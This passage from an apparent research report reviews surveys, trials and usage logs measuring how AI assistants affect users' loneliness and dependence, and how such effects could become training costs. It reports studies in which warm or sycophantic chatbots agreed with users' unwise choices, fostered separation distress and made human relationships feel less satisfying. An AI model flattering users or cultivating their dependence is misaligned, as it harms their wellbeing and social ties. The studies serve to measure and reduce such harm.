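where $n_A$ and $n_C$ are the numbers of people who answered. If 130 of 5,000 users and 30 of 5,000 people in the comparison group become new cases, the cost is 0.026 − 0.006, or 0.020. The 95% range is about 0.015 to 0.025. Only random assignment to the two groups would show that the assistant caused the difference.

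*Addicted, attached, or just delegating?* found that researchers mostly surveyed people only once, often with scales they had written themselves or borrowed from research on other technologies.

### A year with Character.AI users

Zhang, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Living with AI Companions*, surveyed 1,182 adult users of Character.AI in the United States, and 439 of them again about a year later. They recruited participants through Prolific, a website for paid research participants. In both surveys, participants used a scale from 1 to 7 to rate six statements about life satisfaction, good and bad feelings, loneliness, belonging and support. They also reported how intensively they used chatbots, whether they used them for companionship and how readily they confided in them.

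Intensive users tended to stay intensive. A person one standard deviation above average at baseline was 0.43 standard deviations above average a year later, other things equal. Intensity at baseline had no significant direct link with later wellbeing, but each additional standard deviation of intensity at follow-up was associated with wellbeing 0.08 standard deviations lower, after adjusting for baseline wellbeing. This association is small, and the researchers measured both sides of it in the same survey, so unhappiness may have led people to use chatbots more intensively, rather than the reverse.

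Heavier users also spent less time with other people in person, and people who spent less time in person had lower wellbeing. Time in person accounted for about −0.02 of the association between intensity of chatbot use and wellbeing, while −0.06 remained. The remainder was not statistically significant in the full sample, but it was significant, at −0.11, among the 331 people who still used chatbots. These estimates don't support Zhang and colleagues' conclusion that time in person mainly explains the link between chatbot use and wellbeing.

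The study also could not detect harm that happened before its baseline, and by then nearly half the participants had used Character.AI for more than a year.

Almost 63% of participants did not return, largely because many had left Prolific. The odds of returning were about 37% lower for each additional standard deviation of intensity and about 27% lower for each additional standard deviation of wellbeing. Because happier people were more likely to drop out, the difference between average life satisfaction among everyone at baseline (4.99) and among those who returned (4.41) does not show a fall of 0.58.

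The team used a Heckman correction, which has two steps. The first is a model of how likely each person was to return, given their baseline answers. If $z_i$ is a person's score in that model, the second step adds the term

$$
\lambda_i=\frac{\phi(z_i)}{\Phi(z_i)}
$$

to the model of wellbeing. Here $\phi$ is the height of the standard normal curve at $z_i$ and $\Phi$ is the area to its left. The term is largest for people who returned against the odds. If hidden reasons for returning also affect wellbeing, it should absorb some of their influence.

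The correction works best when some variable affects whether people return but not their wellbeing. The best candidate was the number of tasks a person had already completed on Prolific, which strongly predicted whether they came back. The coefficient on $\lambda_i$ in the wellbeing models was close to zero, which is mildly reassuring. Zhang and colleagues accept that the method can't remove bias from all the factors they did not observe.

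### Five weeks of emotional conversations

*Longitudinal Study on Social and Emotional Use of AI Conversational Agent* (Chandra, Hernandez and colleagues, 2025) was a shorter study, mostly by Microsoft researchers, that included a comparison group and direct questions about dependence. The researchers asked one group to talk to ChatGPT, Copilot, Gemini or Pi about personal matters for at least 10 minutes a day, while the comparison group used the internet and AI as usual. Eighty-nine active users and 60 people in the comparison group finished, and about a quarter of participants dropped out. Everyone completed six surveys between the start and the end.

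The researchers subtracted the comparison group's change on each measure from the active users' change. Attachment to the AI rose by 60.77% among active users and by 27.78% in the comparison group, a difference of 32.99 percentage points. By the end, 36 of the 89 active users agreed that they felt attached. One participant, P112, cried when saying goodbye to ChatGPT.

Overall dependence hardly differed between the groups.

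| Measure of dependence | Change, active users | Change, comparison group | Difference in percentage points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Overall | +8.96% | +9.68% | −0.72 |
| Over-reliance | +15.26% | +10.28% | +4.98 |
| Excessive use | +8.61% | +9.72% | −1.11 |
| Harm to other parts of life | +3.93% | +4.17% | −0.23 |
| Withdrawal | +18.35% | +16.11% | +2.24 |
| Loss of control | +8.99% | +18.33% | −9.34 |

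None of the differences in the last column was statistically significant. Within the groups, only the rise in withdrawal among active users and the rise in loss of control in the comparison group were significant. A developer who surveyed only active users might have blamed the emotional conversations for the rise in withdrawal, although withdrawal rose by almost as much in the comparison group. The study tested 20 measures this way, so about one would cross the usual significance threshold by chance even if nothing had changed.

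A cost based on attachment would have penalised these assistants, but one based on dependence would not. The dependence result is more relevant to harm but imprecise. The 95% range for overall dependence runs from a fall of 11.69 points to a rise of 10.25, so a meaningful increase remains possible. Chandra and colleagues also acknowledge that five weeks may be too short.

A training cost should measure changes in users' ratings in points rather than percentages. On a five-point scale, a move from 1 to 2 is a rise of 100% and a move from 4 to 5 is a rise of 25%, so percentages would give most weight to people who started near the bottom.

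### Why honest surveys still go wrong

Some users don't notice the harm. The man in the study by Vecchione and colleagues who felt withdrawal only after cutting back might have truthfully denied any problem a month earlier. Several dependence questions also require people to predict how they would feel without the chatbot, and someone who has never gone without it may guess badly. A planned break of a few days followed by a short survey would let people report how they felt instead of predicting it.

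People may also give the answers they think the researcher wants. In the Microsoft study, the team had asked active users to discuss emotional topics, and the users knew the team could read their conversations. This may have encouraged some to report a closer bond. Embarrassment can lead users to understate their bond instead. At follow-up, Character.AI users rated how proud they were to tell people about their use at an average of 2.84 out of 7. If users learn that their answers could change an assistant they love, they have another reason to hide a problem.

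People's standards for how much social contact is enough can shift too. Suppose a woman used to see friends three times a week and felt lonely when she saw them only once. After a year of nightly conversations with an assistant, she sees them once a month and considers that normal. Her loneliness score may not change. Counts of social contact are less affected by shifting standards, so Fang and colleagues also asked people how many friends and relatives they had seen or heard from since the previous week.

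The same score may also mean different things for different people. *Initial Psychometric Evaluation of the Problematic Use of Generative Artificial Intelligence Scale* (Wang, Huang and colleagues, 2026) surveyed 19,484 Chinese students and examined whether its scale worked the same way for both sexes and across school types. It surveyed the students only once, so it could not test whether a score's meaning changed for the same student over time.

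### When dependent users don't answer

Suppose again that 200 of 10,000 users are harmfully dependent, that everyone who replies answers accurately, and that half of the other 9,800 users (4,900) reply. The estimate then depends on how many of the 200 dependent users reply.

| Dependent users who reply | Cases among the replies | Estimated cases per 10,000 users |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 100 of 5,000 | 200 |
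| 40% | 80 of 4,980 | 161 |
| 25% | 50 of 4,950 | 101 |
| 10% | 20 of 4,920 | 41 |

At 25%, the survey misses about half the harm. The usual 95% range, 73 to 129, would not include the true figure. Sending the same survey to more people would narrow the range but leave it centered on the wrong figure.

Developers could try to correct this with usage data. Suppose 150 of the 200 dependent users are among the 1,000 heaviest users, and the other 50 are among the remaining 9,000. The developer weights the replies so that each usage group counts in proportion to its actual size. If dependent users in each group still reply half as often as everyone else, the estimated number of dependent users rises only from 101 to 106. Weighting by usage helps when heavy use explains who fails to answer, but here dependent users reply less often than others with similar usage.

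Pursuing a random sample of the people who did not reply would be more effective. Of these 5,050 people, 150, or about 3%, are dependent. If the developer samples 500 of them and persuades them to answer, perhaps by paying them well, about 15 will be dependent. Scaling up gives about 150 dependent people among those who did not reply, and adding the 50 already known gives 200. The error range is wide, roughly 125 to 275, but it is centred on the true number. This works only if nearly everyone in the smaller sample answers.

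Wrong answers can also bring a survey's estimate close to the true rate while misidentifying who is dependent. Suppose again that 50 dependent users reply, but only 35 of them recognise the problem, and 1% of the 4,900 others wrongly report one. The survey then finds 84 cases, or 170 per 10,000, which is close to the true rate of 200. But 49 of those 84 people aren't dependent, so a developer who used the answers as harm labels would penalise the assistant mostly for conversations with the wrong users.

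### Single questions inside the app

Asking one question per topic inside a product is cheaper than sending a long survey. *Functional outcomes and naturalistic engagement with a purpose-built conversational AI* (Van Swearingen, Hull and colleagues, 2026) did this with 1,284 new users of Ash, a mental health chatbot. Users answered within a week of joining and again after four weeks. Two of the paper's four authors work for the company that makes Ash.

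| Question | Range | Start | Week 4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Life satisfaction | 0–10 | 4.96 | 5.46 |
| Satisfaction with relationships | 1–9 | 4.50 | 5.03 |
| Sleep quality | 0–10 | 4.38 | 5.02 |
| Days out of the home in the past week | 0–7 | 4.83 | 5.10 |
| Belief in having special abilities | 1–4 | 2.19 | 2.18 |
| Working with Ash towards agreed goals | 1–5 | 3.38 | 3.64 |

The fifth question checked whether the chatbot inflated people's opinions of themselves, and the average answer hardly changed. The other measures improved by a small but statistically significant amount. The study had no comparison group, and people often start using a mental health app when they feel unusually bad, so many would probably have improved anyway.

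Short questions can measure group averages well. The standard error of the average change in life satisfaction was about 0.07 points. But individual changes had a standard deviation of about 2.6 points, five times the average improvement, so one user's answers are weak evidence of whether that person was helped or harmed.

Scales with more questions reduce this noise. The six wellbeing questions in the Character.AI study had an internal consistency of 0.88. If the questions are roughly interchangeable, one of them alone would have a reliability of about 0.55, and its typical error would be nearly twice that of the full scale. A single question also can't cover both parts of harmful dependence.

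In-app questions also miss people who no longer open the app. The Ash participants used the app on an average of 17.7 days out of 28, compared with 12.4 for a random sample of users who were still active in the fourth week. Neither group included users who had left earlier.

In the Ash study, more active days were associated with slightly better outcomes, and Van Swearingen and colleagues suggest encouraging users to return regularly. In the Character.AI study, heavier use was associated with lower wellbeing. The two studies covered different products and periods, and neither shows that use caused the outcome. The Ash team also did not ask whether people had lost control of their use, so their results are a poor reason to train an assistant to bring users back more often.

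A developer can sensibly ask many users one or two questions and give a random sample of them the full scale. It can then check how well the short answers match the long ones, and whether they still match after the assistant changes.

### Precise enough for training, or only for auditing

A survey can't score individual responses. If someone uses an assistant daily for 90 days and then completes a survey, they give one judgement about 90 conversations, without indicating which ones mattered.

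Surveys can still guide training, but more slowly, because a developer using a constrained method could adjust the weight on the cost after each survey. This is reasonable if the whole error range, including the error from people who did not answer, falls on one side of the budget. In the example with 50 cases among 4,950 replies, the true number is about 100 if dependent users reply as often as others, 200 if they reply half as often and 400 if they reply a quarter as often. With a budget of 150, the developer can't tell whether the assistant meets it, and should use the survey only for auditing until a follow-up of non-responders shows whether it does.

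A survey needs more replies to detect a smaller improvement. To have an 80% chance of detecting a fall in dependence from 2% to 1% of users, a developer needs about 2,300 replies for each version of the assistant. To detect a fall from 2% to 1.6%, it needs about 17,300. A large company could collect that many a few times a year, but not for every small change to a model.

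## Using randomised trials to find out what an assistant causes

A survey can show that heavy users of an assistant are lonelier than other people, but not that the assistant made them lonely, because lonely people may use it more. If a developer penalised an assistant in training for all the loneliness among its users, the assistant could most easily reduce the penalty by driving lonely people away.

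Folk and Dunn followed more than 2,000 adults in four Western countries for 12 months in *How Does Turning to AI for Companionship Predict Loneliness and Vice Versa?* (2026). Loneliness may lead people to seek companionship from chatbots, which may then make the loneliness worse, according to Hedrih (2026) in *Turning to chatbots when lonely may exacerbate feelings of loneliness, study finds*. Following people over time helps to show which came first, but something else, such as a divorce, could still cause both the loneliness and the chatbot use.

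### How random assignment helps

Statisticians call this problem confounding. Suppose 2,000 of an assistant's 10,000 users were lonely before they started using it. Half of the lonely users become heavy users, compared with one in eight of the others. Over 90 days, 6% of the lonely users and 1% of the others lose touch with their friends, however much they use the assistant.

| | Heavy users who lose touch | Light users who lose touch |
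|---|---|---|
| Lonely at the start | 60 of 1,000 | 60 of 1,000 |
| Not lonely at the start | 10 of 1,000 | 70 of 7,000 |
| Everyone | 70 of 2,000 (3.5%) | 130 of 8,000 (1.6%) |

Heavy users are twice as likely to lose touch with their friends, even though the assistant has no effect on anyone. Let $Y(1)$ be what would happen to a person as a heavy user, $Y(0)$ what would happen to the same person as a light user, and $D$ the kind of user they actually are (1 for heavy, 0 for light). The difference between the groups then has two parts:

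$$
\mathbb{E}[Y\mid D{=}1]-\mathbb{E}[Y\mid D{=}0]
=\underbrace{\mathbb{E}[Y(1)-Y(0)\mid D{=}1]}_{\text{effect of heavy use}}
+\underbrace{\mathbb{E}[Y(0)\mid D{=}1]-\mathbb{E}[Y(0)\mid D{=}0]}_{\text{difference that existed anyway}}
$$

In this example the effect is zero, and the whole difference of 1.9 percentage points existed anyway.

If a researcher tossed a coin for each person instead, each group of 5,000 would include about 1,000 lonely people. About 100 people in each group would lose touch, so the difference would disappear. A researcher could also adjust for loneliness statistically, but only after measuring it. Random assignment balances the groups, on average, even on things nobody thought to measure.

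Researchers can randomise how an assistant behaves, what people discuss with it, or whether they can use it. A developer who wants a training cost mostly needs trials that randomise the assistant's behaviour, because training changes behaviour.

### The MIT and OpenAI trial

Fang and colleagues asked people to use ChatGPT for at least five minutes a day for 28 days. They randomly assigned each person to one of three modes (text, a neutral voice or an engaging voice) and one of three conversation types (personal, non-personal or open-ended), which made nine groups. They analysed data from 981 people.

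One of their main results was that people who spent more time with ChatGPT each day ended the month lonelier and more dependent on it, and socialised less. This result did not come from the random assignment, because participants chose how long to talk, and their daily averages ranged from one minute to 28. The researchers adjusted for each person's scores at the start, which removes some of the confounding but does not account for events during the trial. For example, someone whose marriage broke down in the second week might have become lonelier and talked to ChatGPT more as a result. People who had used companion chatbots before the trial also ended it more dependent, so some of the vulnerability probably predated the trial.

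The differences between the randomised groups were small. On a scale from 1 to 5, emotional dependence was an estimated 0.07 points lower with the neutral voice than with text, and 0.11 points lower with the engaging voice. Compared with open-ended conversations, personal ones lowered dependence by 0.06 points but raised loneliness by 0.03 points on a scale from 1 to 4.

These estimates adjust for the time people spent with the assistant, which the assignment affected. People assigned the engaging voice spent an average of 6.16 minutes a day, compared with 4.35 for those assigned text. If an engaging voice harms people by keeping them talking, the adjustment removes that harm from the estimate. A training cost should use the total difference between the groups, including any effect of longer use.

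The trial also had no group without a chatbot. Average loneliness fell slightly over the month, but the researchers acknowledge that holidays or the season could explain this.

In *AI emotional support is better only when chosen*, Shi, Fang and colleagues (2026) later analysed whom the same 981 people would choose to talk to about personal issues. Participants could choose more than one option. Overall, the share choosing AI rose from 25.4% to 31.9%, and the share choosing a human fell from 82.1% to 76.5%. The change depended on what people had discussed.

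| Assigned topic | Would choose AI, start to end | Would choose a human, start to end |
|---|---|---|
| Personal | 31.6% to 43.2% | 82.6% to 72.3% |
| Open-ended | 24.9% to 34.4% | 80.5% to 75.1% |
| Non-personal | 20.2% to 19.0% | 83.1% to 81.6% |

The odds of choosing AI at the end were about three times as high in the personal group as in the non-personal group, after adjusting for people's initial preference for AI. But 31.6% of the personal group and 20.2% of the non-personal group had already chosen AI at the start. If the groups were about equal in size, chance alone would rarely produce such a large gap. The researchers excluded many of the 2,539 enrolled participants for missing tasks or using ChatGPT too little, and these exclusions, along with dropout, may have caused the gap. If people left for reasons linked to their assignment, the groups were no longer fully random.

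Shi and colleagues also ran two experiments that support the result. They randomly assigned people to discuss an emotional experience for five minutes with either an AI or a human stranger. Afterwards, 70.1% of those who had talked to the AI said they would choose an AI next time, compared with 45.5% of those who had talked to a stranger. The difference appeared whichever partner people had initially wanted.

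A preference for AI is not in itself harmful, because someone may add a chatbot to the people they already confide in. Shi and colleagues did not track whom participants actually turned to. The fall in the share of participants choosing a human is more worrying, but that choice was also only a stated preference.

### Wanting an assistant more while liking it less

Psychologists distinguish between liking something (getting pleasure from it) and wanting it (feeling driven to seek it out again). The two usually go together, but in addiction people can keep wanting something they enjoy less and less. *Neural steering vectors reveal dose and exposure-dependent impacts of human-AI relationships* (Kirk, Davidson and colleagues, 2025) tested whether a warm, friendly AI produces this pattern.

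The researchers ran two trials with a total of 3,534 UK adults, using Llama-3.1-70B, an open model from Meta. They varied the model's warmth with a steering vector, a list of numbers added to a model's internal activity to push its behaviour in one direction. They trained the vector on pairs of replies, one relationship-seeking and one relationship-avoiding. The relationship-seeking replies included humour, simulated emotion, claims of lived experience and signs of personal interest in the user.

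The researchers then multiplied the vector by a number, $\lambda$, which works like a dose. At $\lambda=1$ the model was at its warmest, at −1 it was cold and formal, and at 0 it behaved normally. They used the vector instead of a written instruction to be friendly, which would have been simpler, because users can talk a model out of an instruction. In tests, the steered model kept its style even when a simulated user asked it to change.

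In the larger trial, 2,028 people signed up to talk to the model for 5–10 minutes every weekday for four weeks. The researchers randomly assigned each person to one of five values of $\lambda$, to emotional topics or UK policy debates, and to a model with or without memory of earlier conversations. In the other trial, 1,506 people had a single session and answered a follow-up survey about a month later.

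In the first conversation, people rated the warm models (those with $\lambda$ above 0) about 11 points more engaging than the cold ones on a scale from 0 to 100. By the twentieth, the gap had shrunk to 4 points, because people tired of the warm models and grew fonder of the cold ones. They never found the warm models more helpful. A developer who collected ratings only after the first conversation would have overestimated how much people would enjoy the warm models a month later.

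Wanting, by contrast, increased. Each week, participants rated the statement "I feel sad that my conversations with the AI are finished this week", which the researchers used to measure separation distress. Averaged over the month, separation distress was 6 points higher with warm models. It rose in every group, and a little faster with warmer models. Most of the rise came in the final week, when people were about to lose access, so some of it may have been ordinary sadness about the ending. But interest in seeking AI companionship in future was also almost 6 points higher among people who had used warm models, and a single session had no such effect a month later.

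Attachment peaked at moderate warmth, around $\lambda=0.5$, and was lower for the warmest model. The researchers estimated that the median model released in 2025 was at about $\lambda=0.28$. A training penalty that simply rose with warmth would therefore be largest for the warmest model, even though people became more attached to a moderately warm one.

### The dependency profile and the number needed to harm

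Kirk and colleagues also estimated, for each person, whether liking and wanting had risen or fallen over the month. This gave four profiles.

| | Wanting rose | Wanting fell |
|---|---|---|
| Liking rose | 45.2% (both grew) | 13.8% (healthy satisfaction) |
| Liking fell | 23.0% (signs of dependency) | 18.1% (both faded) |

To compare the groups, they used the number needed to harm (NNH), which comes from medical research. It is the number of people who must be exposed to something for one more person to be affected:

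$$
\text{NNH}=\frac{1}{p_{\text{exposed}}-p_{\text{comparison}}}
$$

Here $p$ is the share of each group with the dependency profile. The NNH was 23 both for warm models compared with cold ones and for emotional topics compared with political ones, which means a difference of about 4.3 percentage points in each case. For people who had both a warm model and emotional topics, compared with people who had neither, the NNH was 11, a difference of about 9.1 percentage points.

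The estimate for warmth is imprecise. Its one-sided *p*-value was 0.025, which puts the difference about two standard errors above zero and implies a 95% range of roughly 0 to 8.7 points. The true NNH could therefore be as low as 11, or high enough that warmth hardly matters. The evidence for the combination is stronger, with a range of roughly 3 to 15 points.

A person with this profile may not be harmfully dependent. Someone who enjoyed the conversations slightly less each week and felt slightly sadder when they ended would fit it, even if they could stop easily and nothing else in their life had suffered. The trial did not measure whether people had tried and failed to cut down, or whether their work or sleep had suffered.

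Warmth also had no detectable effect on wellbeing. The researchers combined standard questionnaires into two scores, one for emotional health (mainly depression, anxiety and general wellbeing) and one for social health (mainly loneliness and social connection). The difference between warm and cold models was 0.00 standard deviations for emotional health (95% range −0.05 to 0.05) and 0.04 for social health (95% range −0.02 to 0.10). Warm models improved people's mood straight after a conversation, but this benefit also faded.

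People who discussed emotional topics ended with slightly worse emotional health (0.06 standard deviations) than people who discussed politics. Compared with people in the single-session trial, the politics group had improved and the emotional group had stayed about the same. Kirk and colleagues suspect that emotional conversations took the place of something more useful rather than doing direct damage. The comparison is only suggestive, because they did not randomly assign people between the two trials.

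### Three weeks of agreement

Warmth and flattery often occur together. Kirk's team found that steering the model to be warmer also made it more sycophantic, meaning it agreed with users more than it should. Ibrahim, Hafner and colleagues (2026) varied agreement itself in *Sycophantic AI Makes Human Interaction Feel More Effortful and Less Satisfying*.

The researchers recruited 1,400 US adults and analysed data from 1,364. People in three groups each had 12 conversations over three weeks with a version of GPT-4o, which affirmed the views of one group, stayed neutral with another and challenged the third. A fourth group had no AI. Every conversation was about a personal matter in which the user had done or was considering something unwise, such as neglecting sleep or refusing to help someone. They chose these topics because agreeing with the user could do real damage, so the effects may be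 smaller in everyday use.

People usually preferred to take personal problems to friends and family. On a seven-point scale, this preference was 0.37 points weaker among people who used the sycophantic AI than among those who used the neutral one. People in the sycophantic group were also less satisfied with their real social interactions, at 5.51 out of 7 compared with 5.70. They spent no less time with other people, but they felt almost as well understood by the AI as by the people in their lives. The researchers think this comparison made real conversations less satisfying.

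These effects are small, about a fifth of a standard deviation. The preference for advice was one of four primary outcomes. There was no significant difference in the other three, which were feeling understood by other people, intellectual humility, and rating oneself above average. Social satisfaction was an exploratory measure, so another trial is needed to confirm that effect. Sycophantic AI did no better or worse than the other two versions on emotional wellbeing.

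The researchers did not find stronger effects among people with weaker social ties. Vulnerability can still confound comparisons between users, because vulnerable people can have worse outcomes without responding more strongly to the assistant. A developer who protected only lonely users from flattery would miss much of the effect.

In a separate experiment with 500 people, 54.6% chose to continue with the sycophantic AI after trying all three versions. They mostly said it understood them best, not that it gave the most useful advice. A reward based on users' choices would therefore favour the version that made people less satisfied with their social lives.

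### Taking the assistant away

All of these trials asked people to talk to an AI, whereas *AI Deactivation Reduces Loneliness and Increases Social Interaction* (Zhao, Wang and colleagues, 2026) reports a trial that asked people to stop using AI assistants. In the trial, which ran from May to July 2026, the researchers randomly assigned 625 active ChatGPT users in the US to give up AI assistants for 14 days (306 people) or one day (319 people). A browser extension blocked 36 AI web addresses and checked participants' ChatGPT accounts for messages sent from any device. Most participants used ChatGPT mainly for productivity, and only 3.2% of the conversations the researchers collected were about relationships or personal reflection.

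Loneliness fell by 0.10 standard deviations more in the 14-day group than in the one-day group. The 14-day group also met people in person more often and felt more supported. They worked for about as long as before. Some asked a relative for a recipe or a colleague for ideas instead of ChatGPT, though only 7.7% of their written answers explicitly mentioned turning to people instead.

Neither emotional state nor general wellbeing changed significantly. A drop in loneliness may take more than two weeks to improve mood, or the drop may be too small to matter much.

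Two weeks after the trial, the 14-day group was still 0.16 standard deviations less lonely. They said they were using AI less, but ChatGPT records from those who shared them showed no significant difference in use. The lasting effect may have come from habits they formed during the break and kept up afterwards, such as eating lunch with colleagues, rather than from using less AI.

The trial has several weaknesses:

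- People knew which group they were in. Someone who has agreed to give up AI for two weeks may decide to see more friends, or may expect to feel less lonely and report it.
- More people left the one-day group. Of those assigned to it, 74.3% completed the final survey, compared with 85.9% of the 14-day group. The bonus was $5.71 for one day and $80 for 14 days, which may explain why. The researchers got similar results after adjusting for this, but no adjustment can fully replace the missing answers.
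- Some people did not comply. Among those who finished, about 19% of the 14-day group used AI at some point when they shouldn't have. This probably makes the effect of a full break look smaller than it is.
- Participants had to accept $40 a week to stop using AI. People who cannot bear to stop would probably refuse, so the trial may have left out the most dependent users.

The effect was larger among people who had held a ChatGPT account for longer, but did not vary with how much time they spent on AI each day. This is another reason for developers not to measure harm by hours of use.

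### What adding and removing exposure can show

Removing an assistant tests the whole product as people already use it, including habits that took months to form. A trial that gives people a new chatbot cannot reproduce those habits. Removal trials also remain possible when nearly everyone uses AI and researchers can no longer find new users to study.

But a trial that takes the assistant away cannot show which of its behaviours caused the harm. Loneliness could have fallen in Zhao's trial because participants lost the flattery, lost the friendly conversation, or had to ask colleagues for help instead. Changing the assistant's tone would mainly affect the first two, so penalising warmth would achieve little if the assistant displaces other people by giving competent help.

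Removing the assistant can also give a misleading estimate of harm. Someone who lost most of their friends over a year with an assistant won't get them back in a fortnight, so a short break would underestimate the damage. A very dependent person might feel worse during the break because of withdrawal, which could make the assistant look beneficial.

Varying the assistant's behaviour between groups avoids some of these problems. Everyone uses the same product, usually without knowing which version they have, and the groups differ in something that training can change. But the comparison can't detect harm that both versions cause equally. If a warm and a cold assistant both replace a nightly phone call to a friend, the trial won't show how losing that call affects loneliness.

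The choice of comparison also matters in trials that add a chatbot. In UBC's *Texting with a stranger beats a chatbot at easing loneliness* (2026), 296 first-semester students spent two weeks texting another student, chatting with a supportive chatbot or writing one sentence a day in a journal. Only texting another student reduced loneliness, so the chatbot did no harm compared with the journal but was a poor substitute for a person. In *A Longitudinal Randomized Control Study of Companion Chatbot Use* (2025), people used a companion chatbot or played word games for 21 days. Loneliness did not differ significantly between the two groups, though chatbot users reported a stronger desire to connect socially after one and two weeks.

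### Where the trials agree and conflict

| Trial | Random comparison | What differed | What did not clearly differ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fang and colleagues, 28 days | Text or voice, and three kinds of topic | Small differences in dependence and loneliness, and a shift towards AI for personal issues | Personal topics did not raise dependence |
| Kirk and colleagues, 4 weeks | Warm or cold AI, and emotional or political topics | Separation distress, interest in AI companionship, dependency profile | Effect of warmth on emotional and social health |
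| Ibrahim and colleagues, 3 weeks | Sycophantic or neutral AI | Preference for advice from people, social satisfaction | Time with others, emotional wellbeing |
| Zhao and colleagues, 2 weeks | 14 days or one day without AI | Loneliness, social support, contact in person | Emotional state, general wellbeing |

Across the trials, a few weeks of use can change what people want from an AI and whom they would turn to, while average emotional wellbeing hardly changes. Shorter exposure can also affect behaviour. *Tailored to you* (2026) cites an experiment by Luettgau and colleagues in which people reported following an AI's advice on health, careers and relationships after talking to it for 20 minutes.

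Kirk's and Fang's trials conflict on personal conversations. In Kirk's, emotional topics raised reliance by 8.6 points out of 100. In Fang's, personal topics slightly lowered emotional dependence, yet the same people became more willing to take personal issues to an AI. The results may differ because the trials measured different things. Kirk's reliance score covers wanting to discuss problems with the AI and acting on its advice, while Fang's dependence scale covers needing the chatbot and feeling distress without it. A person can ask for advice without feeling that need. Need and distress are closer to harmful dependence, so Kirk's reliance result should carry less weight in a training cost.

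The results on loneliness also seem to conflict. Loneliness fell when Zhao's participants gave up AI, but a warmer AI did not worsen social health in Kirk's trial. Both results can be true if an assistant displaces contact with other people whatever the assistant's tone. The evidence on social satisfaction is less clear. Ibrahim's team found that sycophancy reduced it, but the improvement when Zhao's participants gave up AI was not quite statistically significant.

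A developer can use the results of these trials to calibrate a training cost for dependence or loneliness, but not for eroded trust, because none of the trials compared the accuracy people expected from the assistant with its actual accuracy.

### What a few weeks can miss

As with surveys, an average can hide serious harm to a minority. Kirk's 95% range for the effect of warmth on emotional health went down to −0.05 standard deviations. An average fall of that size could mean that 5% of users each declined by one standard deviation and nobody else changed.

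Rare harm is also hard to detect by counting cases. About 800 people in Kirk's trial had a warm model and about 800 had a cold one. A trial would need about 2,300 people per group to have a good chance of detecting a difference between a harm rate of 1% in one group and 2% in the other.

Slow harm is even harder to detect. If dependence takes three months to develop, a four-week trial ends too soon, however many people take part. Researchers could keep following participants after a month-long experiment ends, as Zhao's team did for two weeks. This would catch delayed effects of a short exposure, but not the effects of using an assistant for a year.

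Trials also expose people to less risk than real-world use. Kirk's participants talked for 5–10 minutes on weekdays, had a button for reporting harm and received information about human–AI relationships at the end. No ethical researcher would randomly assign an isolated teenager to spend several hours a night with a chatbot designed to keep them talking. Effects measured with GPT-4o and Llama-3.1-70B, which are now old, may also differ in size from those of newer assistants.

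### Turning an effect into a cost

The NNH converts easily into a cost per user exposed. If every extra case counts as one unit, the cost is 1/NNH. For warm, emotional conversations, this is 1/11, or 0.091. But the extra cases in Kirk's trial are people with a dependency profile, and only some of them will be harmed. If $f$ is the share of extra cases that become harmful dependence and $w$ is the cost of one harmed person, the cost is

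$$
c=\frac{w\,f}{\text{NNH}} .
$$

No trial has measured $f$, and the answer depends heavily on it.

| Share of extra cases that become harmful ($f$) | Cost per user exposed, with NNH = 11 and $w=1$ | Harmed people per 10,000 exposed |
|---|---|---|
| 5% | 0.0045 | 45 |
| 20% | 0.018 | 182 |
| 50% | 0.045 | 455 |

In the earlier example, 200 of 10,000 users were harmfully dependent, a cost of 0.02 per user. Warm emotional conversations would raise that cost by less than a quarter if $f$ were 5%, but would more than double it if $f$ were 50%. To estimate $f$, a developer could follow people with the profile for several months and ask whether they had tried and failed to cut down, and whether their sleep, work or friendships had suffered.

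Even this would miss some harm, because people outside the profile can also become dependent. Someone who enjoys and wants an assistant more each week may later lose control of their use. It would be better to run a larger, longer trial, directly count the people with harmful dependence in both groups, and use the difference between the two groups' shares as the training cost.

The cost applies only to people who receive the behaviour. Suppose 3,000 of 10,000 users have regular emotional conversations with a warm assistant. At an NNH of 11, about 273 more of them would show the dependency profile than if they had discussed politics with a cold assistant. If $f$ is 20%, about 55 of these would be harmed, and the average cost across all 10,000 users would be 0.0055.

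A developer should work with the difference in risk rather than the NNH, because if a new version has no effect, the difference is zero but the NNH is infinite and cannot be averaged. The developer should also keep the uncertainty with the estimate. The 95% range for warmth alone runs from about 0 to 0.087 extra profile cases per user, so a cautious developer might base the training penalty on a figure near the top of that range until a better trial narrows it.

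With an average difference such as 0.19 points of social satisfaction, the researchers would still have to choose how large a fall matters, say one full point, and count the people in each group whose satisfaction fell at least that much.

Each of these costs also depends on what is being compared. Kirk's figure of 23 compares warm models with deliberately cold ones, so a developer who made a typical assistant slightly less friendly could not assume that the change lowers the cost by 1/23 per user. The developer would need to test the versions it might release. Some constrained training methods require every cost to be zero or more, and for these the least harmful version can serve as the zero point. Any harm that all the versions share would then be hidden, so the developer would still need an occasional removal trial to find out whether even the best version leaves people lonelier than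 having no assistant.

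## Finding signs of dependence in usage logs

Most users never take part in a survey or a trial, but a company automatically records when each user opens its assistant, how long they stay and how often they come back. This telemetry could provide leading indicators, which are early measurements that predict a later harm. It doesn't record harm directly, so developers can only use it as a source of proxies, which are measurable quantities that stand in for the harm.

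### Seven possible markers

| Marker | What it might indicate | Innocent explanation |
|---|---|---|
| Time per day | The assistant is crowding out other activities | A deadline, or a disability that makes the assistant useful all day |
| Night use | Lost sleep, or distress when nobody else is awake | Shift work or a new baby |
| Regularity | A habit the person no longer chooses | A daily language lesson |
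| Rapid return after a usage limit | Craving, or difficulty stopping | The limit interrupted a half-finished task |
| Length of time as a user | Routines that now depend on the assistant | A satisfied customer |
| Narrowing of topics | Preoccupation with one worry or one relationship | A thesis, or a house move |
| Drift from practical to emotional use | The assistant is replacing other people | A bereavement, after which emotional use fades |

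How often people use a chatbot seems to be a better sign of dependence than how long each session lasts. *Always Want to Use it for Everything* (Milton, Ajmani and colleagues, 2026) surveyed 290 Americans aged 18 to 25, of whom 74 agreed that they were dependent on chatbots. These 74 typically used chatbots several times a day and said their use had increased a lot, while the others typically used them several times a week and said their use had increased a little. The groups did not differ clearly in session length. But even the 74 mostly disagreed with the statements on existing dependence scales, so their feeling of dependence may not mean they had been harmed.

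Night use is more common among people with symptoms of depression. In *Depression Symptoms and Relational Patterns in 187k ChatGPT Histories*, Sehgal, Folk and colleagues (2026) collected the ChatGPT histories of 766 people who had also completed a depression questionnaire. People with at least moderate symptoms had 14.2% of their conversations between 11 p.m. and 5 a.m., compared with 9.7% for the others. Insomnia could explain the difference even if ChatGPT didn't keep anyone awake.

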